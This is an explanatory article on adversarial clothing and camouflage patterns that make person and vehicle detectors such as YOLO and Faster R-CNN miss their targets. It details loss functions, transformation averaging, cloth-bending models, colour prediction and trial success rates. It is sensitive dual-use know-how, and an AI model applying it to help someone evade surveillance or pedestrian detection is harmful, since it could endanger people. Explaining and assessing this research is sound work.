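# Adversarial clothing and vehicle camouflage: how the attacks on person and vehicle detectors were made, and what their trials showed

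## What a detector reports and what counts as hiding from it

Adversarial clothing and adversarial vehicle camouflage carry a computed pattern that makes an object detector miss the person or vehicle underneath. A detector is a model that finds objects in an image and gives each one a box, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (Terven and Cordova-Esparza, 2023) lists driverless cars, traffic monitoring and video surveillance among the uses of YOLO, a popular family of detectors. Because detectors have such uses, researchers want to know how they fail. Researchers have put adversarial patterns on boards, shirts, whole outfits and car bodies, filmed the results and published success rates. Those rates look alike but often measure different things. A shirt that "hides" its wearer does so from a particular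 detector at a particular setting, and the reader needs to know both to interpret the claim.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong. Early studies altered only digital images. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces the later move to printed objects. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues fooled a face recognition system with a patterned eyeglass frame. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues made an image classifier misread a stop sign by putting black and white stickers on it, and an adversarial stop sign soon deceived object detectors as well. In 2019 a cardboard patch hid the person holding it, and Xu and colleagues then moved the pattern onto a T-shirt, where wrinkles distort it. All the person-hiding work up to that point used adversarial patches, which are optimised patterns that cover a limited area.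 Later researchers turned to full-coverage textures, which extend over a whole garment or vehicle. *AdvTiles* (2026), a paper on camouflage clothing, is part of this later work.

### One image, step by step

Given a photograph of a street with one pedestrian in it, a detector first outputs far more boxes than the street has objects. The original YOLO, introduced by Redmon, Divvala and colleagues in *You Only Look Once* (2015), lays a 7 × 7 grid over the image and predicts two boxes for each cell, 98 in all. Its successor YOLOv3 outputs 10,647, according to *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacking the later stages of detection. Most of these boxes cover road, wall or sky and have very low scores, but several cover the pedestrian.

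The original YOLO calculates a person score for each box by multiplying two numbers. The first combines the chance that the box holds any object with how well the box fits it. The second is the chance that the object, if there is one, is a person. If these numbers are 0.9 and 0.94, the score is about 0.85. That does not mean there is an 85% chance that a person is there, because the score also depends on how well the box fits.

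Next, the software discards every box whose score is below the confidence threshold, which the operator or researcher chooses. Suppose three boxes on the pedestrian survive, with scores of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.62. They are near copies, and a last step called non-maximum suppression leaves only the one that scored 0.85. As Terven and Cordova-Esparza describe it, the software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains.

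If a pattern lowers the score of only the top box, the box at 0.80 takes its place and the detector still finds the pedestrian. To hide someone, a pattern has to bring every box on that person below the threshold, so its success depends on the highest score that remains.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, an area of 20,000 pixels. A predicted box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right shares 16,000 pixels with it, and together the two cover 24,000, so the IoU is 16,000 / 24,000, or 0.67. A box around only the top 80 pixels of the pedestrian, roughly the head and chest, has an IoU of at most 8,000 / 20,000, or 0.4, even though it lies entirely inside the true box. Researchers also use IoU when they score a test,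 to decide whether a predicted box counts as correct. Work on adversarial clothing usually requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

### The detector families

The steps above describe the YOLO family, which predicts all its boxes in a single pass over the image. Several developers have released models under the name. *YOLO26* (Chakrabarty, 2026) tabulates the versions from 2015 to 2026, and all of them except YOLOv10 and YOLO26 need non-maximum suppression. Ultralytics, which develops YOLO26, lets users run the model with or without that step.

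*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that works in two stages. The first proposes regions likely to contain some object, and the second assigns each region a class and adjusts its box. The paper reports accuracy using only 300 proposals per image.

Transformer-based detectors relate all parts of the image to one another and output a fixed number of predictions. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the first widely used model of this type. DETR is trained so that each object matches exactly one prediction and every spare prediction takes the class "no object", which makes duplicate removal unnecessary. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version fast enough for live video.

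A claim to have beaten "YOLO" is incomplete without the version number. Xu and colleagues tested their T-shirt on YOLOv2, published in 2017, while a 2026 trial of thermal clothing used YOLOv9, from 2024.

### How the threshold decides a miss

Suppose the pedestrian now puts on a patterned shirt, and the score of the best remaining box falls from 0.85 to 0.45. The same detector, with the same shirt and camera, still reports the person at a threshold of 0.3 but misses them at 0.5 or 0.7, because the software discards boxes that score below the threshold.

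Thresholds above and below 0.45 are in ordinary use. Xu and colleagues used 0.7. In the physical trial for *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ignored boxes that scored 0.5 or lower. Ultralytics' online demonstration of YOLO26 shows a setting of 0.25.

| Confidence threshold | Where it appears | Best box at 0.85 | Best box at 0.45 |
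|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Ultralytics, online demonstration | found | found |
| 0.3 | the example above | found | found |
| 0.5 | Zhang and colleagues, physical trial | found | missed |
| 0.7 | Xu and colleagues, T-shirt tests | found | missed |

A high threshold favours the attack, and an operator who can accept more false alarms may lower it and detect some of the people the shirt had hidden. A high threshold can still be a fair choice. Xu and colleagues point out that anyone who deploys a person detector has to trade missed people against false alarms, and at a threshold of 0.7 both of their detectors still found more than 97% of people in normal clothes. They also plotted detection accuracy over a range of thresholds for normal clothing and for the adversarial shirt, which is more useful than a rate at one threshold.

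### Recall, average precision and attack success rate

Recall is the share of the people present whom the detector finds. If a set of images contains 20 people and the detector finds 18, recall is 18 / 20, or 0.9. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right. If it drew 24 boxes to find those 18 people, precision is 18 / 24, or 0.75. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision.

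Average precision (AP) summarises that trade-off over all confidence thresholds. For example, a test set contains four people, and the detector outputs five boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40. The third box is on a coat stand and the fifth is on a shadow. The other three are each on a different person, so one person has no box. As the threshold falls from 1, the detector finds the first two people while precision is still 1. When it finds the third, three of the four boxes so far are correct, so precision is 0.75. Each person contributes a quarter of the recall, so AP is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.69.

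Suppose the person detected at 0.85 puts on the patterned shirt and the score drops to 0.45. The order of the five boxes stays the same, so AP stays at 0.69, but recall at a threshold of 0.5 falls from three people in four to two in four. AP falls only when wrong boxes move above right ones in the ranking or when a right box disappears, and evaluators usually count even very weak boxes. Robinson and colleagues, for example, used a threshold of 0.01 for their benchmark runs. A pattern can therefore defeat a detector at its working threshold while barely changing AP.

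An AP close to zero is a strong result, because it means the detector works at hardly any threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on computer-rendered people. Its AP for the person class was 88.52% when the clothes had random patterns and 0.03% when the same clothes had the team's optimised texture.

AP figures from different papers need care when compared, because the formula varies. Terven and Cordova-Esparza explain that PASCAL VOC and COCO, two standard image collections, have different ones. COCO's averages over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so a poorly placed box earns less credit. On that scale, Ultralytics gives 40.9 to 57.5 for the five sizes of YOLO26 with non-maximum suppression, and Robinson and colleagues report passing 60. Zhang and colleagues used only the 0.5 requirement, which is more lenient, so badly placed boxes are a less likely explanation for their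 near-zero figure.

Most physical trials report attack success rate (ASR) as their main result. ASR is the share of test images in which the attack counts as successful. *VFACamou* (2026), another paper on printed camouflage, uses the simplest formula, which is one minus the fraction of frames in which the detector finds the person. If the detector finds the wearer in 60 of a video's 200 frames, the ASR is 1 − 60 / 200, or 70%. When every frame contains one wearer, this equals one minus recall for that person.

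The formula counts every miss as a success, including misses the pattern didn't cause. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), volunteers in ordinary clothes had an ASR of 7.12% indoors and 8.38% outdoors. A pattern with an ASR of 10% in such a setting would have almost no effect.

Papers also define success differently, and small details of the definition matter. Zhang and colleagues counted an image as a success if no person box above their confidence threshold had an IoU over 0.5 with the true outline. Under this rule, the earlier box around the head and chest, with its IoU of 0.4, does not count as finding the person, even at a confidence of 0.9, although a guard watching the screen would see a box on the intruder.

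### A wrong label and an unrecognised face

The original YOLO multiplies a box's confidence by its class estimate, so a person score can fall in two ways. The box confidence can drop from 0.9 to 0.48 while the class estimate for "person" stays at 0.94. The person score is then 0.45, and at a threshold of 0.5 the screen shows nothing. Alternatively, the box confidence can stay at 0.9 while the class estimate shifts, say to 0.1 for "person" and 0.8 for "umbrella". The person score is then 0.09, but a box labelled "umbrella" remains on the screen with a score of 0.72.

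Xu and colleagues distinguish between a detector that draws no box around the wearer and one that draws a box with the wrong label. They aimed for the first outcome, which they call a disappearance attack. The success rule of Zhang and colleagues considers only person boxes, so a wearer labelled as an umbrella would count as hidden. Software that counts visitors would miss the wearer in either case, but a vehicle that brakes for any obstacle in its path would still have a box to respond to if the wearer were mislabelled.

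A person detector reports whether there is a person in an image and where, while a face recognition system compares a face with stored faces and returns an identity or no match. The face recognition system has to locate the face first, and Terven and Cordova-Esparza note that developers have adapted YOLO models for this too, but a face detector looks for a different object than a person detector does. A shirt that removes the "person" box leaves the face in view, so a face recognition system working on the same frame may still identify the wearer. The patterned eyeglass frame of 2016 attacked identification and was not tested against a person detector. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues scored only person boxes, so their percentages are not evidence that anyone escaped identification.

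### Known and unknown detectors, rendered and printed patterns

Whether the designers optimised the pattern on the detector they then tested changes the result as much as the threshold does. If they did, with full access to that detector, the test is a white-box attack. If they optimised it on a different detector, the test measures transfer. Xu and colleagues tested their T-shirt pattern both ways. When they designed and tested on the same model, the attack success rate was 74% for YOLOv2 and 61% for Faster R-CNN. When they designed on one and tested on the other, it was 13% and 10%. The detectors date from 2015 and 2017, but the gap shows why a white-box rate cannot stand in for the rate against an unknown camera system.

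It also matters whether the garment was actually made. In a digital test, a computer inserts or renders the pattern into images, while a physical trial films the real object. The 74% attack success rate on YOLOv2 comes from a digital test. Xu and colleagues then printed the shirt and filmed 24 videos of people walking in it or beside it, and the average success rate on the same detector was 57%.

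The loss can be far larger, and the digital figure may not predict it. Zhang and colleagues optimised a clothing texture on plain Faster R-CNN and tested it on that detector and on a copy behind a filter that dampens sharply varying parts of the image. In the digital test the texture defeated both, with an AP of 0.03% on the plain detector and 0.87% behind the filter. When two actors wore clothes printed with the texture, the ASR was 96.09% on the plain detector but 28.12% behind the filter.

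## Optimising a pattern for a board or a T-shirt

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) optimised a patch against YOLOv2 that hid a person who held it in front of their body. The patch was cardboard and measured about 40 cm by 40 cm. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all have the same shape and nearly the same colours. People differ in build, clothing and pose, and have no fixed spot for a patch, so the team needed one pattern that would work on many different photographs.

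They began with a square patch of random colours. They ran YOLOv2 over the training photographs of the Inria collection, which mostly show pedestrians at full length, and pasted the patch at the centre of every box it drew around a person. Then they ran the detector on the altered photographs, calculated which small colour change in each pixel of the patch would lower the score, made those changes and repeated the cycle. Developers use the same calculation, backpropagation, to adjust a detector's internal weights during training, but here the weights stayed fixed and only the patch changed.

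### The three parts of the loss

The loss is the number that the optimisation tries to make small. Thys and colleagues added up three terms:

L = D + αN + βV

D is the detector's highest score in the image. N measures how far the patch's colours are from colours a printer can produce, and V measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. The team chose α and β, the weights on N and V, by experiment.

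The non-printability score, N, is the sum of each pixel's distance from the closest printable colour. On a grey scale from 0 to 1, with printable greys at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, a pixel at 0.95 adds 0.15 and a pixel at 0.5 adds nothing. Including the term makes sense because screens can show colours that ink cannot reproduce, and a pattern that depends on them will not print accurately. Thys and colleagues published no run without the term, so its contribution is unknown.

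V is the total variation. For each pixel, the software squares the differences from the next pixel down and the next pixel across, adds the squares and takes the square root. A pixel at 0.9 whose two neighbours are both at 0.1 adds √(0.64 + 0.64), or about 1.13, to the total. A pattern with a low total has soft blotches of colour instead of fine speckle.

Xu and colleagues later found direct evidence that the smoothness term helps a printed pattern. They varied its weight when they optimised their T-shirt pattern for YOLOv2. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 lowered the attack success rate in the digital test from 82% to 74%, but raised it from 51% to 57% when someone wore the printed shirt. They suggest this is because a real camera may not capture sharp detail well.

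*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019), a study of patterned posters and sweatshirts, used the smoothing term for another reason. When software shrinks a patch to fit a person in a photograph, it skips some of the pixels, which are therefore rarely optimised. Smoothing keeps them similar to their neighbours. On a version of Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues measured an AP of 78.7% for people without a patch, 24.5% with the smoothed patch and 26.9% with one optimised without smoothing. Smoothing improved the attack only slightly, and the test was digital, so it does not show what a camera can resolve.

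### Which score to lower

Like the original YOLO, YOLOv2 scores a box's confidence, here called objectness, separately from its classes. Thys and colleagues made one patch to lower objectness, one to lower the "person" score and one to lower the product of the two. They pasted each patch, and a control patch of random noise, into the Inria test photographs and measured the detector's recall at a confidence threshold of 0.4.

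| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Optimised to lower the class score | 77.58% |
| Optimised to lower objectness × class score | 39.31% |
| Optimised to lower objectness | 26.46% |

Lowering the class score tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector scored that class above "person". The team expected such a patch to transfer poorly to detectors trained without teddy bears. Lowering the objectness score instead makes the detector less likely to report a box at all, whatever its label.

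The advantage of targeting objectness depends on the detector's design. YOLOv10, released in 2024, has no objectness score, so *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) optimised patches to lower the raw "person" confidences in both of the model's sets of predictions.

Recall without a patch was 100% because Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own boxes as the correct answers, so anyone the detector missed in the original photographs was not counted. Random noise lowered recall to about 87%, presumably because it covered part of the body, so the optimised colours account only for the further drop to 26%. In the example images where the best patch failed, it was off the centre of the person, whereas during optimisation it had always been at the centre.

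The team then printed the patch and filmed people holding it. They judged that it worked "quite well" if the holder kept it in the right position, but they gave no success rate for the printed board. The 26% figure comes from the digital test.

### Expectation over Transformation

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail when the board tilts or the light changes. Thys and colleagues therefore made random changes to the patch before pasting it, rotating it by up to 20 degrees either way, resizing it, changing its brightness and contrast, and adding noise. The principle, called Expectation over Transformation (EoT), comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017). EoT means optimising a pattern for its average effect over random changes of position, size, light and noise.

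Suppose pattern A lowers a person's score to 0.05 when the board faces the camera, but leaves it at 0.90 when the board tilts by 15 degrees. Pattern B gives scores of 0.30 and 0.36 in the same two positions. Optimising for the straight view alone would select A. EoT would select B, because its average score over both views is 0.33, compared with 0.475 for A. B also keeps the score below a threshold of 0.5 in both positions.

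Athalye and colleagues attacked an image classifier, a model that gives the whole image one label. They wanted it to report a chosen wrong class for an object that still looked nearly normal to a person. Their objective was to maximise

the average over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original colouring, x′ the altered one, y the wrong class and t a random transformation. P is the probability that the classifier assigns to y, d is the visible difference between the two colourings, and λ is the weight of that difference. Nobody can calculate the average over every possible view, so the team drew new random transformations at each step and averaged over those. Thys and colleagues dropped the term for visible difference, since their board did not have to resemble anything.

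Athalye and colleagues tested the method on real objects by 3D-printing a turtle and a baseball and photographing each 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. It identified the turtle correctly in 2% and the baseball in 10%. It classified unaltered prints of the same objects correctly every time. This is good evidence that an averaged pattern can still work after printing and from different viewpoints, at least on a rigid object and against a classifier. Making a pattern work across a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change.

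The measured benefit is less clear for patterns that hide people. Wu and colleagues printed one poster with a pattern they had optimised using random transformations, and another with a pattern they had only resized. The first lowered AP more, but the difference in success rate was smaller.

### A checkerboard shirt and a formula for folds

Rotating and resizing a pattern treats it as a flat sheet, which suits a board, but a T-shirt creases and stretches as its wearer walks. To record those movements, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. When camera calibration software finds every corner of the squares in a frame, it provides 128 reference points (8 × 16). Comparing the positions of these points between frames shows how the cloth has deformed.

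The points in two frames first have to be paired up, which is awkward because the whole shirt moves and the software misses some checkerboard corners. The team marked four corners of the shirt region by hand and used them to align the frames. They then matched each checkerboard corner to the nearest one in the other frame and kept the pair only if the two were within a set distance.

From the matched pairs they calculated a thin plate spline, a formula that bends an image smoothly so that chosen points move to given places:

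Δ(x, y) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), where U(r) = r² log r

Δ is the distance that the pixel at (x, y) moves in one direction. The formula is applied once for horizontal movement and once for vertical. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the pattern as a flat sheet. If a₀ is 5, a₁ is 0.1 and the other coefficients are zero, a pixel at x = 0 moves 5 pixels to the right and a pixel at x = 100 moves 15, so the sheet becomes a tenth wider. The sum adds the bending. It has one term for each reference point, and rᵢ is the pixel's distance from point i.

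The unknowns are the three a's, plus one c for each reference point, for a total of 131 in each direction if all 128 points are available. Solving a system of linear equations gives their values. The solution reproduces the measured movement at every reference point and fills in smooth movement between the points.

During optimisation, the team bent the pattern with these splines before placing it on the wearer, which extended EoT to folds recorded from real cloth. They also made a version with the other transformations but no bending. In digital tests, bending raised the success rate from 48% to 74% on YOLOv2 and from 34% to 61% on Faster R-CNN. Those tests used the same scenes as the training films, so the printed shirts are the better check. With the printed shirts, the gain was nearly as large, from 37% to 57% of frames on YOLOv2 and from 26% to 47% on Faster R-CNN.

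A thin plate spline only moves pixels, so it doesn't model the shadow inside a crease or an arm across the chest. Both versions of the shirt could fail when a hand covered much of the pattern.

### Predicting the printed colours

Xu and colleagues predicted how each colour would look after printing instead of using the non-printability score. They found it hard to choose a suitable weight for the score, and the way its value changes makes optimisation difficult.

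They printed a chart of colours on a T-shirt, photographed it with an iPhone X and matched 960 digital colours with their photographed versions. They then fitted a quadratic regression, a formula that predicts the photographed colour from the digital values, their squares and their products. During optimisation, they inserted the pattern into each frame in its predicted colours. The non-printability score only penalises colours the printer cannot produce, whereas the regression also accounts for colours that come out duller or shifted.

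The formula applies to one combination of printer, fabric and camera, so another combination would need a new chart. Xu and colleagues did not report results for a shirt made without the colour prediction, so it is unknown how much the prediction contributed.

For each training frame, the software therefore added a little random noise to the pattern, bent it, converted its colours and placed it over the shirt. It then varied the scale, brightness, contrast and blur of the wearer's region, and finally the brightness of the whole scene.

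### The loss on the highest person score

Since the highest remaining score decides whether the detector finds the wearer, Xu and colleagues based their loss on it:

f = the largest value of max(pⱼ, ν) among the boxes j that overlap the person sufficiently

For YOLOv2, pⱼ is the confidence score of a "person" box. Any score below the constant ν counts as ν, so the optimisation gains nothing by lowering such a score further. The overlap condition excludes boxes on other people in the frame.

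If three boxes on the wearer score 0.85, 0.80 and 0.62, the loss is 0.85, and the first corrections to the pattern reduce that box's score. Once it falls to 0.79, the second box has the highest score, and the next corrections reduce that one. For Faster R-CNN, the team pushed the boxes towards "background", the class that detector assigns to regions without an object. They added the smoothness term to the loss and averaged over all training frames and random transformations.

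### One pattern for two detectors

Because their patterns transferred poorly, Xu and colleagues also optimised a single pattern for YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together. An obvious way to do this is to minimise the average of the two losses. The average can look good even if the pattern defeats one detector and barely affects the other. The team's alternative was a min-max method, which gives more weight to the detector that the pattern is fooling less. It chooses the pattern that minimises, and the weights w₁ and w₂ that maximise,

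w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ − (γ/2) · [(w₁ − ½)² + (w₂ − ½)²]

plus the smoothness term. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The part in square brackets is a penalty for moving away from equal weights, and γ sets its strength.

Suppose the losses are 0.8 for Faster R-CNN and 0.4 for YOLOv2. If γ is zero, there is no penalty and all the weight goes to Faster R-CNN. If γ is very large, the weights stay at one half each. Xu and colleagues set γ to 1, which here gives 0.7 to Faster R-CNN and 0.3 to YOLOv2. The next change to the pattern then mainly lowers the Faster R-CNN score, and the weights shift again as the losses change.

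| Digital attack success rate | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pattern for each detector | 74% | 61% |
| One pattern, average of the losses | 60% | 32% |
| One pattern, min-max | 53% | 47% |

The min-max method raised the lower of the two rates from 32% to 47% but lowered the rate on YOLOv2 by 7 points. Both rates remained below those of the separate patterns. All of these figures come from digital tests, and the team's physical results are for patterns made against a single detector.

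Optimising a patch against more than one detector does not always make it stronger. Wu and colleagues made one patch by adding the losses of YOLOv2 and a version of Faster R-CNN. In their digital test, it lowered AP to 17.5% on YOLOv2 and 23.2% on Faster R-CNN. The patch they had made for YOLOv2 alone was stronger on both detectors, lowering AP to 10.7% and 21.5%.

### What the T-shirt trial measured

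Xu and colleagues filmed 40 videos of people in the checkerboard shirt, each 5 to 10 seconds long, for a total of 2,003 frames. The main text of their paper describes all 40 as training data, but an appendix lists 30 (1,469 frames) for training and 10 (534 frames) for the digital test. The appendix is more plausible, because the team also needed checkerboard videos for the digital test. Testing on training frames would have made the digital rates too favourable.

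For the physical trial, they printed the finished pattern on a white T-shirt and filmed 24 more videos (928 frames) at a different time. Each video showed two or three people walking, one of them wearing the shirt. Some of the places and people were new. The team shot all the videos on an iPhone X and reduced the frames to 416 × 416 pixels. In the digital test, a frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found the person in ordinary clothes, which excludes frames where the detector failed altogether.

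They also printed a shirt using Thys and colleagues' method. They ran the published code on their training frames and made the pattern the same size as their own.

| Method | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| T-shirt method without cloth bending | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| T-shirt method with cloth bending | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

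Only the comparison between the second and third rows isolates a single choice. The first and second rows differ in colour prediction, loss and range of transformations, so the table cannot show which of these changes helped. The worn rates are also averages over settings that differed considerably.

Xu and colleagues' comparison, with its results of 24% and 18%, suggests that the 2019 method does not work well on a moving T-shirt without changes. It does not show that the cardboard patch failed. Thys and colleagues had designed the patch for a rigid board, and in their own digital test it removed about 74% of the people YOLOv2 had found. Xu and colleagues used different images, another pattern size and a stricter rule for success, so their figures can't be compared directly with that 74%.

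### Posters, paper dolls and sweatshirts

Wu and colleagues worked on the same problem at about the same time, with a different loss. They lowered all the candidate boxes together instead of only the highest:

L = the average over images and transformations of Σ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)²

Sᵢ is the raw score of box i, and a positive score means that the detector reports a person. If four boxes score 2, 0.5, −0.4 and −3, they contribute 9, 2.25, 0.36 and 0. The strongest box contributes most, but the next two also count. The fourth is already so far below the cut-off that lowering it further would not help. Wu and colleagues included every box because a detector may place hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes on one person. The two teams used different images and tests, so their results do not show which loss is better.

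Wu and colleagues optimised their patterns on 10,000 photographs of people from the COCO collection, a far more varied set than the checkerboard films. They randomly varied brightness, contrast, rotation, position and slant, and used the smoothness term but no term for printable colours.

In the digital test, YOLOv2 had an AP of 63.6% for people without a patch. A random patch reduced it to 52.0%, a grey one to 48.0% and the optimised one to 10.7%. The optimised pattern resembled a crowd with umbrellas, so the team also tried a similar-looking piece of a Georges Seurat painting. This reduced the AP to 43.4%, much closer to the score with the grey patch than with the optimised one.

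They then printed ten posters and photographed each at 15 locations, from two distances and at two heights. With control photographs of people without a poster, this made 630 images. One poster was the YOLOv2 pattern held upside down, with the same ink, colours and area, and it performed poorly. This is strong evidence that the pattern exploits something specific the detector has learned, since covering the body with bright shapes should work equally well either way up.

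The patterns that did best digitally also tended to do best on posters, but all of them were less effective there. To find out why, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls". They printed 20 COCO photographs and the patches separately, laid the patches on the printed people and photographed the result. Although this involved no cloth or large posters, the patches did only slightly better on the dolls than on the posters. The team concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing. That is plausible, but the dolls were also printed, so the test does not fully separate the effects of printing from those of photography.

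In the last experiment, a person wore eight patterned tops at ten locations. The team photographed the front and back from two distances and added photographs without a pattern, for a total of 360 images. The sweatshirts with YOLOv2 patterns succeeded about 50% of the time against that detector but did not transfer well to other detectors. Larger patterns worked better than smaller ones, and repeating a pattern to cover the whole top did not make it less effective.

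The sweatshirts looked more effective when measured by AP than by success rate, because YOLOv2 often drew several partial boxes on a wearer it had detected. The extra boxes lower precision, and therefore AP, even though the person is still detected. For the same reason, subtracting the 50% success rate from a digital AP result would not show how much of the effect was lost between screen and cloth. The 50% is also hard to compare with the 57% reported by Xu and colleagues, who used video frames and a different cut-off.

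The two studies got different results from simulating how cloth bends. Wu and colleagues made one pattern with random thin plate spline warps, and it did worse than the ordinary version on posters, on clothing and in the digital test. They suspect that the warps made the optimisation too difficult. Simulated bending helped Xu and colleagues, possibly because they took their warps from a filmed shirt and tested people in motion. A third project, *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), also modelled wrinkles and the curve of the body. Its success rates against YOLOv2 were 86.56% in the digital test, up to 100% for people standing still and up to 77% for people moving. The physical figures are best cases, but they suggest that still photographs, such as those of Wu and colleagues, are an easier test than people in motion.

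In the trial, the sweatshirts hid their wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time and did less well against the other detectors. The project page, University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak* (2019), goes further, advertising patterns that evade "most common object detectors".

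## Covering the whole garment so that it works from every side

The boards and T-shirts of 2019 and 2020 carried one pattern on the chest, which works best when the wearer faces the camera. When the wearer turns 60 degrees away, a flat patch 30 cm wide looks only 15 cm wide, and from the side it disappears. On a body, the patch also curves out of sight.

Covering the shirt with copies of the patch only partly solves the problem of viewing angle. From an angle, the camera may see the right half of one copy beside the left half of the next, a view the pattern was not optimised for. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the segment-missing problem. They measured it by pasting patterns onto people in the Inria photographs and running YOLOv2. The complete 2019 cardboard patch lowered AP from 1 to 0.352. Pieces cut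 at random from a sheet filled with copies of that patch lowered it only to 0.827, not far below the 0.963 they measured with random colours.

### AdvTexture: a pattern that works wherever it is cut

The team's solution, AdvTexture, is a texture that covers the whole garment, and any piece of it is meant to lower the detector's scores. They began by training a generator, a small neural network that turns a grid of random numbers into a pattern. Each of its seven layers applies the same calculation at every position, so a larger grid produces a larger cloth with the same kind of pattern throughout. A 9 × 9 grid with 128 numbers in each cell produces a pattern 324 pixels square.

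The generator's loss was

L = (S + αV) / β − I

S is the average confidence score of the detector's boxes after the software pastes generated patches onto people, using EoT and random cloth bending. V is a smoothness term like the one in the earlier work. I measures how closely each pattern depends on the numbers that produced it, and rewarding it stops the generator from making the same pattern every time. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

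In the second stage, the team froze the generator and searched for its best input. They optimised a block of 4 × 4 cells, or 2,048 numbers, and repeated it to fill larger grids. To cut a 9 × 9 grid, the software starts at a random cell and wraps around to the opposite edge each time it reaches the end of the block. A row that starts in column 3 uses columns 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 and 3. Joining the opposite edges of a square gives a ring shape called a torus, so the team named the technique toroidal cropping. Because the cuts can start at any cell, the optimisation also covers the joins between copies, which are not optimised when a finished patch is repeated across a shirt.

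Randomly cut pieces of the finished texture lowered AP to 0.362, almost as much as the complete 2019 patch did. Without the second stage, AP was 0.470. Toroidal cropping applied directly to pixels, with no generator, gave an AP of 0.664, so most of the improvement came from the generator.

For the physical trial, the team printed the textures on polyester and hired a tailor to make T-shirts, skirts and dresses. Three people turned slowly in a circle 2 m from a camera, once in a laboratory and once on a brick path outdoors. The team took 32 frames from each video, which gave 192 per garment. With an IoU requirement of 0.5, they calculated the ASR at nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and averaged the results. The average doesn't depend on a single threshold, but it isn't directly comparable with an ASR measured only at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

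| Detector | T-shirt with random colours, mean ASR | AdvTexture T-shirt made for that detector, mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 85.5% |

The control garments make this good evidence that the texture caused the misses. The 70.1% figure for YOLOv3 applies only to wearers who appear at a size that suits the pattern, because the team halved the size of the frames before running that detector. YOLOv3 detects small, medium and large objects in separate branches. The medium branch handled most people in the training photographs, but the people in the full-size video frames were too large for it.

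Against YOLOv2, the T-shirt succeeded nearly every time from the front and back but less often from the side, where less of the cloth is visible. The amount of cloth also mattered across garments, with a mean attack success rate of 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt and 28.7% for a skirt. The T-shirt's rate fell from 79.1% at 1.6 m to 25.7% at 7 m.

### AdvCaT: camouflage built from movable points

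AdvTexture is very conspicuous. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) presents the group's next method, AdvCaT, which limits the design to digital camouflage, a pattern people already wear. The pattern consists of blocky, irregular regions in a few colours.

AdvCaT has a fixed set of colours, and each colour has several control points on the cloth. In its simplest form, every pixel takes the colour of the nearest point, which divides the cloth into polygons known as a Voronoi diagram. Moving a point changes the shape of the regions around it. With a strict nearest-point rule, however, a pixel keeps its colour until it suddenly switches, so the software cannot calculate the effect of a small movement. The team therefore gave each pixel a probability for each colour:

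wᵢ = Σ exp(−dᵢⱼ / α), pᵢ = wᵢ / (sum of the weights for all colours)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance from the pixel to control point j of colour i, and α sets how gradual the boundaries are. For a pixel 10 units from the only green point and 20 from the only brown one, an α of 10 gives weights of 0.368 and 0.135, so the probability of green is 0.73. With an α of 2, the probability is 0.993, almost the same as under the strict rule.

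Each pixel needs one colour, so the software adds a random number to the logarithm of each colour's probability and picks the colour with the highest total. During optimisation it uses a smooth approximation of that choice, called Gumbel-softmax. The optimisation adjusts the positions of the control points and part of each random number. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how large that part is.

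The loss has two parts:

L = D + c · Σ exp(−d² / σ²)

D is the sum, over the training images, of the confidence score of the person box that best overlaps the true outline. Xu and colleagues had instead lowered the highest score among the boxes on the wearer. The second part keeps control points of the same colour apart, because crowded points create tiny regions. Two points in the same place add 1 to this part's sum, while two points 3σ apart add almost nothing. The sum is then multiplied by the constant c, which sets its weight.

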